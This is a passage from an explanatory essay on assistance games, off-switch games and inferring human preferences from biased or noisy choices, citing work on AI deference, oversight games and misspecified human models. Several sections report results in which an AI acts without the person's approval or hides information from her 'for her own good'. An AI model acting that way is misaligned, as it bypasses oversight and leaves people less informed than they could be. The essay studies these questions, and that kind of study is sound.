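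They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks each one separately to see whether any set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and didn't make the others perform worse. But it wouldn't help the tea drinker, because there are only two drinks and either order makes sense by itself.

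### When the AI knows things the person doesn't

The off-switch game and the model of Milli and colleagues are both assistance games. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a more general form in which neither side sees everything. At each step t, the world is in a state s, the human takes an action aᴴ and the AI takes an action aᴬ. These determine a shared reward R, the probabilities of the next state, and what each of them observes. The reward also depends on the human's private preferences, θ. Both try to maximize

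$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t;\theta)\right]$$

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The best pair of strategies can be extraordinarily hard to compute.

Hidden information undermines the off-switch theorem even if the human never makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a woman asks an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

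| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her approval, she blocks the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, so the average payoff is 1. The AI does best if it runs legacy code without asking and waits for her approval only when the code is modern. The four combinations then yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. Even though she is perfectly rational, she does better when the AI sometimes acts without her approval.

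The AI's silence is useful here because it has no other way to tell her what it knows. If it could tell her which code it had, she would allow only the two good combinations, the average payoff would rise to 2, and the AI could always defer. Partial communication doesn't reliably make the AI defer more. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

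Making the human better informed can also reduce deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always waits, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the AI runs one of two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. So an AI's willingness to defer is a poor measure of how well its overseer is doing.

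Garber and colleagues then consider a human who judges an action by what she has observed, without asking herself why the AI chose to consult her. They cite experiments suggesting that people often reason roughly this shallowly when they can't coordinate in advance. The same odd effects on deference remain, and giving her more information can now also lower the payoff, which never happens when both sides play as well as possible. So an AI that wants the best for her could have a reason to keep her less informed.

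*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the same game but specifies a small set of utilities for the AI that guarantee deference. It also penalizes any opening move that permanently removes future options. The AI is built to value deference, so its deference no longer depends on confidence in the human's judgement.

### Withholding information to prevent mistakes

Emmons and colleagues more directly study the incentive to keep people less informed. They say an AI interferes with observations if it gives the human less information than it could have with an otherwise equivalent action.

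In one example, someone has to choose between two flags for a terminal command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The AI can show her a manual, which states the value of each flag, or a short summary, which states only which flag is better. After reading the summary, she values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7. A rational human picks the better flag whether she reads the manual or the summary, and gets 4 on average.

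A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 does better with the summary than with the manual. With the summary, she always sees a gap of 4, picks the wrong flag 1.8% of the time, and averages a payoff of 3.93. With the manual, she almost never picks the wrong flag when the gap is 7, but she does so 27% of the time when the gap is 1. Her average payoff falls to 3.86, so an AI that maximizes her payoff will hide the manual.

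Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't represent length or difficulty. The summary helps only because it makes minor decisions look more important than they are, so the person takes more care over them. A real person might respond this way, but she might also be more careful with a manual that explains what each flag does.

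The result also reverses if she makes more mistakes. At β = 0.5, the manual yields 3.71 and the summary 3.52, and the two yield the same payoff at a β of about 0.77. Making the large gap obvious helps a very error-prone human more than avoiding small losses on the minor decision. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information never lowers the payoff when β is close enough to 0. At high β, extra information lowers the payoff if it shows only how much better the best option is. An AI would therefore need a good estimate of her β to know whether withholding information helps her.

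An AI may have reasons other than a person's mistakes to interfere with what she sees. If it knows which software versions will work but can't tell her, it may hide the incompatible ones from a list, which helps even a perfectly rational user. It may also interfere to learn preferences that her ordinary choices don't reveal. Suppose she cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processing and only a little about the brand of its processor. If both available machines are of the same type, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. The AI can learn which type she prefers by making one machine look like the other type. This works only because she chooses whatever seems best at the moment. If she could tell the AI her preferences, it wouldn't need to disguise the machine.

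A simulation with five products shows how these motives interact. Each product has two qualities, and the human can see one of them. The AI can see the other quality for two of the products and can hide any product from her. When her choices are almost random, the AI does best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her. As she becomes more rational, hiding products wastes more of what she knows, so the AI does better by hiding fewer.

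Emmons and colleagues don't call any of this deception, because a human who knows the AI's strategy can still hold accurate beliefs, only less precise ones. Many real users wouldn't know the strategy, so they may find it hard to tell an AI that hides information for their own good from one that hides it for other reasons.

### Reviewers who can only spot danger

In later work, Overman and Bayati (2025) examine how little competence an overseer needs. *The Oversight Game* describes a repeated game in which an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human overseer chooses whether to trust it or check. She can intervene only if it asks and she checks. In one simulation, the AI's existing route across a grid runs through lava that appeared after its training. The overseer doesn't know the AI's goal, and when she intervenes, she picks at random among the moves that avoid the lava.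 The AI still learns to ask near the lava and act elsewhere, and the overseer learns to check near the lava and trust the AI elsewhere. The AI reaches its goal without touching the lava.

This is encouraging, because people can often recognize a disaster without knowing the best plan. But the simulated overseer always recognizes lava when she checks, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Overman and Bayati also ran a more realistic test with software tools, but language models played both roles, so it doesn't show how well people would do.

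Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an AI can't benefit from acting more independently in a way that harms the human. One condition is that asking lowers the AI's payoff. Another is that whenever the AI or the human changes behaviour, the change in that party's payoff matches the change in a single shared quantity. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as requirements that a designer has to build in.

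The reverse question is when a person should hand her decisions to an AI. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that an ideally rational person should hand over every kind of decision only if the AI is almost perfectly aligned with her. They describe such results as "lower bounds on the alignment challenge", because real systems are harder to understand than the ones in their model.

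That is reasonable as a point about AI systems, but human mistakes have the opposite effect. Their test requires the AI to do at least as well as the best option by the person's own judgement, which a real person won't always choose. In the example with ±4, a robot acting alone averages 0.8. A person who would average 2.4 by deciding herself should keep control, while one who decides at random and averages 0.4 would gain by giving it up. Assuming an ideal human therefore overstates how well aligned an AI must be before handing over decisions is an improvement. But the person still has to judge whether the AI meets that standard, and she can be wrong about that.

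## Why mistaken choices can reveal more than perfect ones

A person who never errs is the best one to defer to, but an AI may learn less from watching her. If A is better than B, she picks A every time, whether the difference is tiny or huge. Her first choice shows that she prefers A, but seeing her repeat it doesn't show how strongly.

A Boltzmann-rational person who picks A 73% of the time also reveals how much she prefers it. Solving the two-option formula for the gap in value gives

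$$U(A)-U(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}$$

so with β = 1, A is better by about 1. Her mistakes carry this information because she makes costly ones less often.

### Order and strength

Strength of preference matters when a choice involves risk. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, and an AI has to choose for her between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. Her ranking doesn't settle which is better. But if she picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, then B is about 3 units better than C, and A is about 4 units better than C. The coin flip averages only 2 units better than C, so the AI should choose B.

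*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for people who compare short sequences of actions. With unlimited data and a known β, noisy comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, but in some environments flawless comparisons determine little more than the order of those rewards.

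The flawless person's choices reveal less here only because nobody has asked her about the coin flip. Skalse and colleagues also show that her choices between gambles would determine her values completely, apart from the zero point and unit of the scale. Noise in people's choices therefore helps an AI most when it can't ask about gambles and has to rely on everyday behavior or simple comparisons.

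To infer the strength of a preference from mistakes, an observer must also know β, because choices alone show only the product of β and the gap. An observer who doesn't know β can still tell that the gap that produces 95% is three times the gap that produces 73%, provided β is the same for both questions. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that each person's β is known in advance. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that β should vary with the question and be lower where a bias is likely to distort judgement.

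The observer also needs many choices. If she picks A 73 times out of 100, the gap could plausibly be anything from 0.55 to 1.45. If the true gap is 5, she will make no mistakes in about half of such sets of 100 choices, and the observer then learns only that the gap is large. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares an answer that corrects an obvious spelling error with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the better answer in both cases, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally important. The paper adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers. A reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs, but it first has to learn which pairs are similar.

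Even a precise measure of how often someone chooses A over B reveals little about her preferences unless the observer knows what kind of noise affects her choices. Suppose her opinion fluctuates, so that A seems better by 1 73% of the time and B seems better by 4 the rest of the time. She chooses A 73% of the time, although B is better by 0.35 on average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, point out that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about the noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls reliance on Boltzmann-rational noise in particular "an undesirable crutch".

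### Eight irrational humans

Many human biases are not random noise, so they might not be informative in the same way. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested this with simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They start from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation s to someone who plans perfectly:

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

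For each action a, a rational human adds the immediate reward r to the value of the next situation s′, discounted by γ, and averages this total over the situations that might follow. She then takes the action with the highest average. Changing one part of this calculation at a time produces eight kinds of irrational human.

| Part of the equation | Bias | How the simulated person differs |
|---|---|---|
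| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes takes a worse action |
| Chances of each outcome | Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable her actions' results are |
| Chances of each outcome | Optimism or pessimism | Exaggerates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Underreacts to large gains and losses, and weighs the two differently |
| Adding present and future | Extremal | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
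| Discounting | Myopic discount | Discounts the future too steeply |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Ignores everything beyond a few steps |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic | Discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future |

The simulated people faced 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations each paid one of four rewards, giving 64 possible sets of preferences. A robot that was given the person's bias, including its exact strength, observed her for up to 30 steps and used Bayes's rule to update the probability of each set. Chan, Critch and Dragan scored the robot by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to her true preferences. Lower scores are better, and a robot that assigned equal probability to all 64 sets would score 4.16.

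Every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the robot learned more than it did from a rational person. The advantage grew as the robot watched for longer. With 30 steps, the robot learned most from a strong optimist, then from a person who treated all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then from a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. It learned less at many other settings, especially extreme ones. The comparison used each bias's best setting, so it shows that some irrational people are more informative than rational ones, but not that a typical irrational person is.

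The short-sighted walker on a grid, whose preferences an observer can easily misread, also shows how a bias can help an observer learn preferences. Suppose the distant reward is worth 4, and the nearby one is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational walker heads for the distant reward in both cases. A walker who plans only five steps ahead takes the nearby reward if it is worth anything. An observer who knows how far ahead she plans can therefore tell from her route whether the nearby reward is worth 1 or nothing, which the rational walker's route would not reveal.

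In the third test, a simulated driver wants to merge between two slower cars without losing speed. There are four possible values for how much she cares about speed, so a pure guess has a log loss of 1.386. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges whatever the value is, and the robot learns almost nothing, scoring 1.383. If she plans only five or three steps ahead, she leaves the road to overtake when she cares enough about speed, and the robot scores 0.824 and 0.690 respectively. These scores are about what we would expect if one of the four values makes her overtake when she plans five steps ahead (¾ ln 3, or 0.824) and two do when she plans three (ln 2, or 0.693).

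The robot also drove better after learning from short-sighted drivers. On a scale where the best route scores 1 and driving straight ahead scores 0, it scored 0.939 after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.981 after watching one who planned five, and 0.856 after watching one who planned seven. But Chan and colleagues started the robot's search at the true preferences to keep it from getting stuck on a poor answer, so a real robot would probably do worse.

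All these robots were told which bias the person had. A robot that treated every biased person as merely noisy did much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored her behavior and kept its initial beliefs. This can happen when it becomes confident in the wrong answer. Giving the truth a probability of 0.1%, for example, scores 6.9. Robots told the type of bias but not its strength often still did better than the one that assumed noise, as did robots that mistook a short horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse.

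### Why a rational person can reveal nothing

Chan and colleagues explain these results with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If θ stands for a person's preferences and d(θ) for her policy, the complete rule by which she acts, then

$$I(\theta;d(\theta))=H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid d(\theta))$$

where H(θ) is an observer's uncertainty about her preferences before learning her policy, and H(θ | d(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If there are |Θ| equally likely sets of preferences, a policy can reveal at most log |Θ|.

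Their first proposition is that there are decision problems of any size in which a rational person's choices reveal nothing about her preferences, while some irrational person's choices reveal them completely. In the proof, one action gives a reward of θ, which is always positive, and every other action gives zero. A rational person takes the rewarded action whatever θ is. With three situations and two actions there are eight possible policies, so an irrational person could follow a different one for each of eight values of θ. Her policy would then identify θ, but no one has a bias that encodes preferences this way.

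The second proposition shows that ordinary noise can be just as informative. Suppose option A gives a reward of θ, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and option B gives nothing. A rational person always picks A, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, respectively, so knowing the exact frequency is enough to identify θ. In practice, an observer would need almost 400 choices to distinguish θ = 3 from θ = 4 with 95% reliability.

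A robot that will only face the same two options can copy the rational person without knowing θ. It needs to know θ when the options change. If A becomes a gamble that pays θ 40% of the time and loses 1 otherwise, it is worth taking when θ is 2 or more, but not when θ is 1. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases like this, the robot can learn everything it needs from Boltzmann-rational behavior and nothing from rational behavior.

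This doesn't contradict the limit on joint payoff, because the rational person in these comparisons is individually rational, not jointly optimal. A jointly optimal person could tell the robot which of the four values is right in two choices. She might pick B twice for 1, B then A for 2, A then B for 3, and A twice for 4. If the robot knows the code, she loses 1.75 on average by doing this. The Boltzmann-rational person loses about 0.18 per choice, or around 70 over the hundreds of choices it takes to convey the same information.

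### Teaching and acting well

Real people don't use such codes, but they do act differently when they want to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 60 people to cross a grid of colored tiles, some of which deducted points. One group only collected points. The other group knew that someone would watch their route and use what it revealed on a different grid. These teachers took detours through several safe colors and went back and forth between them. On average, they revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group, but won as many points. A standard algorithm that was not designed to account for teaching still learned the rewards better from the teachers' routes.

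An observer who expected efficient routes might take these loops for mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best way for an expert to do a task is not always the best way to teach it. In their simulations, a robot did best if it expected its teacher to be moderately noisy, and so allowed for some inefficiency. It learned nothing from her if it expected random behavior, and if it expected perfection, many different preferences led to the same route, so she could not show which were hers.

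In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) used the data from the tile experiment to test whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it. A robot that took behavior at face value was at least as accurate as one that assumed teaching, even with people who were trying to teach. This may be partly because people differ. The teaching model described only 70% of the teachers better than the ordinary model did. Real teachers are more informative than individually rational people, but they don't behave in the jointly optimal way the theory assumes.

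### Crowds and people who are still learning

Noise in people's choices can also help an AI that has to satisfy many people. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, 60% of users prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 0.9. B is better on average, but if everyone chooses flawlessly, A wins 60% of the comparisons. If everyone is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, users who slightly prefer A often pick B by mistake, while users who strongly prefer B almost never pick A, so B wins 62% of the comparisons.

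Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show how far this helps. If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee the best average result, however many users there are. For any method, there are cases where the best possible average is higher than what the method achieves by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

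This is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5, and 5 for β = 10, so the guarantee is weaker when users are more reliable. The result assumes all users follow the Boltzmann formula with the same β.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar contrast in people who are still discovering what they like. An observer who knows only that a person's choices become nearly optimal on average can learn which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much better that action is than the others. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and her estimates of her own preferences improve fast enough, an observer who knows β can recover the relative value of every option by counting her choices.

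### What the observer has to know already

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because an experimenter can't assign biases to real people or look up their true preferences to check an inference. They also gave their robot a lot of information: which bias the simulated person had, the discount rate and the real chances of each outcome. The robot had only 64 sets of preferences to choose between.

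Without that knowledge, the problem is much harder. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts 211 unknowns in a problem with ten situations and two actions, including the person's rewards, her discount rate and her beliefs about what her actions will do. Her behavior supplies only ten choice frequencies. An observer can always fit these perfectly by treating the logarithm of each frequency as a reward, but those rewards may give wrong predictions when her circumstances change.

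Short-sightedness creates a further ambiguity. Suppose a person values a reward on the next step at half as much as one now. If entering a room costs 1 and leaving it on the next step pays 2, the two cancel out for her. She behaves as she would if both were zero, so her behavior can't reveal whether they exist. To a more patient person, who values the next step at 0.9, going through the room is worth 0.8. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that for hyperbolic and short-horizon planners, even choices with Boltzmann noise can be insufficient to determine what a patient person with the same preferences should do. This qualifies the driving result, where the robot had only four possibilities to separate. The theorem covers all possible rewards, and the ambiguity may be smaller in typical environments.

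The bias itself can be just as hard to identify. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which studies confirmation bias, finds that a biased user can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment where the rewards have a different scale, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching alone. More varied evidence can help with some of these problems. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes proofs that an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching her in two sufficiently different environments. Watching experts who plan over different horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount rates.

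### Response times

Decision time, like mistakes, is a sign of how strongly someone prefers an option. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are close. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), people use decision times to judge each other's preferences, even when bargaining.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological model in which evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. If r is the gap in value and the threshold is 1, the chance of picking A and the average decision time are

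$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}},\qquad E[T]=\frac{\tanh r}{r}$$

Under the first formula, which is the Boltzmann formula with β = 2, a person picks A 99.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and more than 99.99% of the time if it is 6, so her choices look almost the same in both cases. But she decides twice as fast when the gap is 6. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error in the learned reward grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences when only choices are used, and far more slowly when response times are included. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that response times help most when preferences are strong, and mistakes are then too rare to be useful. Response times may therefore reveal how much a person cares even if she almost never makes a mistake.

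Response times can also replace some assumptions about noise. In the earlier example of fluctuating opinions, the person would probably pick B quickly and A slowly, which would give an observer a reason not to conclude that she prefers A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues derive a condition on response times under which choices reveal which option a person prefers, whatever the distribution of the noise. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that one kind of reward model can't always adapt to a new person from her choices alone, but can if it also has her response times.

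So far, much of this evidence is mathematical. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, and their main analysis assumes that the observer knows both the person's threshold and how long she needs to take in the options. With text, that time can depend on what she is reading. An annotator who spends forty seconds on two long answers may find them almost equally good, or may just read carefully.

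## What goes wrong when the model of human error is wrong

An AI that misjudges why an annotator took forty seconds to respond will also misjudge what she prefers. The same problem arises when an AI infers preferences from people's choices, because some choices are mistakes. The AI can learn from those mistakes only if it has some model of how people make them, and it can't get that model just by observing people more closely.

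Suppose a woman says she wants to finish her novel. Each evening she can either write or watch television. Writing has a benefit of 5 later but takes effort that counts as −1 now, so it is worth 4 overall. Television is worth 1 now. Writing is much better for her, but when she decides what to do, she counts later benefits at three tenths of their value. Writing then seems worth only 0.5 (0.3 × 5 − 1), so she watches television every night.

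### Opposite preferences, identical behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. Her reward function R gives the value to her of every action in every situation. Her planner p turns R into her policy π, and all her biases belong to the planner. An observer sees only the policy, and many different pairs produce the same one. In particular,

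$$p(R)=\pi=(-p)(-R)$$

where −R reverses all her values, and −p treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. The two reversals cancel out. At least five explanations fit the novelist:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her | How an AI would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to watch television | Recommend programs |
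| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates television and always picks the worst option | Switch it off |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by reflex | No reason to do anything |
| Undervalues later benefits | Writing 4, television 1 | She wants to write but procrastinates | Help her write |
| Reverse of the procrastinator | Writing −4, television −1 | She dreads both, writing most of all, but plans as if she wanted them | Hide the manuscript |

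More data won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what a person would do in every situation. If she installs an app that blocks television after eight, that looks like proof that she would rather write. But the AI can still explain her behavior as a preference for television by adding a reward for installing the app.

A scientist would normally reject such a contrived explanation for a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so the policy is never much more complex than its simplest explanation. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three explanations, for instance by rewarding whatever the policy does, so these three are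 always among the simplest. Reversing both signs also takes little code, so the procrastinator and her opposite are about equally simple.

Explanations that are about equally simple can still differ enough to make one much more probable. A common way to favor simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of code, so a ten-bit difference would favor the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. But there is no reason to expect the true explanation to be the shorter one, since an instruction to pick the largest value is as long as an instruction to pick the smallest.

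Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the first three. They argue that a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to tell the procrastinator from her opposite.

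Other measures of simplicity aren't much better. Counting the program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex excludes the first three explanations but allows mixtures of them, such as that the novelist loves television on weekdays and watches it by reflex at weekends.

Random errors are easier to handle than biases, as Armstrong shows in *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*. His example is a shopper who values a keyboard at $25, give or take a random error of about $5. If she first thinks of the last two digits of her Social Security number, her average offer moves a quarter of the way towards that number, so the digits 80 raise it to $38.75. Over many shoppers, the average is about $31.25. An AI that expected only random errors would soon notice a problem, because the average of 100 offers should be within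 about $1 of $25.

Two explanations then remain. Either the keyboard is worth $25 to her and the number biases her, or she makes only random errors and really values the keyboard more after thinking of a high number. The second explanation fits her behavior as well as the first and is about as simple, even though it sounds absurd. An AI buying on her behalf would pay up to $25 under the first and $38.75 under the second. A rule that favored simple preferences would choose the first explanation, but it could misjudge preferences that are in fact complex, such as those about music and cooking.

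### Assumptions that could settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless, but they argue that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as a roughly rational way to choose, and that observation alone can't supply them. The Boltzmann formula already includes one such assumption, that β is positive. Someone with a β of −1 who prefers writing by 3 would behave exactly like someone with a β of 1 who prefers television by 3, and requiring a positive β rules out the first person. That is reasonable for most people most of the time, but it leads to the wrong conclusion about what the novelist prefers to do in the evenings.

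People constantly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Most of the novelist's friends would probably say she is procrastinating. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, which an AI might be able to adopt. But this agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

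The novelist's statement is evidence that she wants to write only if the AI assumes that people usually mean what they say. This model treats speaking as just another action, so without that assumption, the first explanation can account for her words by adding that she enjoys telling people about her novel. The assumption is much weaker than assuming that people always do what is best for them, and few people would reject it. But what people say about their own values can depend on something as trivial as the order of the questions.

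An AI might also look at how a person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases but her reasoning differs, so an observer who knew what each step of her reasoning referred to could tell the cases apart.

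The theorem therefore shows that some assumption is necessary, but it doesn't show that a good one is hard to find. Mild assumptions rule out the stranger explanations in the table, but it is harder to decide how much of the novelist's television watching is procrastination and how much is rest she values.

### Why better predictions don't help

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, but he thinks the problem is wide open even with these advantages.

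With the table, the AI can imitate the novelist perfectly, but that includes watching television when she does. To do better than she does, the AI needs a model of which parts of her behavior are mistakes, so that it can discard them. Christiano therefore calls this model "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply it, because ordinary machine learning works by improving predictions, and the table's predictions are already perfect.

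Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He calls it an "optimistic assumption" that an AI can treat a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract her real values.

### How much damage a slightly wrong model does

Any working system has to rely on some assumption about human error, and that assumption will be at least slightly wrong. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, using the wrong model mattered far more than which bias the person had. But the incorrect models tested were often far off, and a nearly correct one might do little harm.

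*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies an AI that infers a person's preferences from her recorded actions. The AI has a model of how she acts, and it picks the preferences that make those actions most probable under the model. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability.

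Their first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the position of a dial. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as we like, in every situation and for all preferences, but for whom the squared error in the preferences the AI infers is more than half the largest possible. This happens even though each recorded action is the one she was most likely to take.

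In Hong and colleagues' example, someone wants a dial near 0 but greatly overestimates the value of a tiny interval around 1. If the AI sees her choose 1 once, it infers that she wants the dial near 1. But the interval is so narrow that she would hardly ever choose it. The theorem depends on a bias exactly where the data happen to fall, which they consider unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee under two conditions. First, exactly one set of preferences must fit the data best under the true model of the person. Second, the true model and the AI's model must both be strongly log-concave in the preferences. This means that for every action in every situation, a graph of the logarithm of its probability against the preferences must curve downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount c > 0. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further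 can't make the action more likely again. If θ* stands for the true preferences, θ̃ for the inferred ones, and π* and π̃ for the person's true policy and the AI's model of it, then

$$E\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,E\big[D(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The average on the left is over the datasets she might produce. The average on the right is over the situations she encounters, given her true preferences.

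Suppose an AI assumes a β of 1 for someone whose β is about 0.85. If option A is better than option B by 1, she picks A 70% of the time, while the AI's model predicts 73%. With plenty of data, the AI infers a gap of 0.85, so its error is 0.15. If no gap can exceed 1, c is about 0.15 and the theorem limits the error to 0.18. If gaps can be as large as 5, c falls to about 0.007, because choices barely change with the gap once it is large, and the limit rises to 0.85.

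A more accurate human model lowers this upper limit on the error, but the actual error can still rise while staying below the limit. The second condition can also fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is best if an unknown reward is low or high, but not if it is in between.

They also show that for a short-sighted person, D grows at most in proportion to the AI's error about her discount factor, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. In their grid world, the formula allows a D of up to 500 if the AI assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and hers is 0.97. In the example with β, D was about 0.002. Their simulations were more encouraging than the formula, since small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

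Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as its model of how they played became more accurate. This is good evidence about a natural human bias, but the AI had only one number to infer, and the "real human" in the test was a program that imitated all ten players together.

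### Which errors an AI can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which wrong models of human error still give the right answer with unlimited data. Which models qualify depends on whether the AI needs to know only the best policy or how all possible policies rank.

| The AI assumes she is | To learn the best way to act | To rank all policies |
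|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | She must take every action sometimes, and her most frequent actions in each situation must be exactly the best ones | She must be Boltzmann-rational, but β can be wrong |
| Perfectly rational | The assumption must be exactly right | Not guaranteed even if the assumption is right |

So the Boltzmann model is much safer than the perfectly rational one, but it still fails for the novelist, whose most frequent action is not her best one. Even for someone whose most frequent action is her best, the AI can be sure of ranking all policies correctly only if her β is the same in every situation. If she takes more care over some decisions than others, the AI can still learn what is best for her but may misrank the alternatives. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes adjusting β for each response, because lowering it for a whole question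 also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias.

Both models also require the AI to know exactly how the person discounts the future and what chances she gives to each outcome. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if actions make any difference to what happens next, even the smallest error in the discount factor can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The same is true of any error in the chances of each outcome.

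Suppose an AI assumes that a person values a reward on the next step at 0.5 times the same reward now, when the true figure is 0.51. It observes that she likes to walk through a certain room, and infers that doing so is worth 20 to her. It can't tell whether entering is worth 20 and leaving is worth nothing, or entering is worth 10,020 and leaving on the next step is worth −20,000, because both total 20 at 0.5. At 0.51, the second possibility makes the room worth −180, so an AI that settled on it would keep her out of a room she likes.

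An AI that preferred smaller numbers would avoid this mistake, so the worst case may be rare in practice. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions could help, but the restriction must not exclude the true one.

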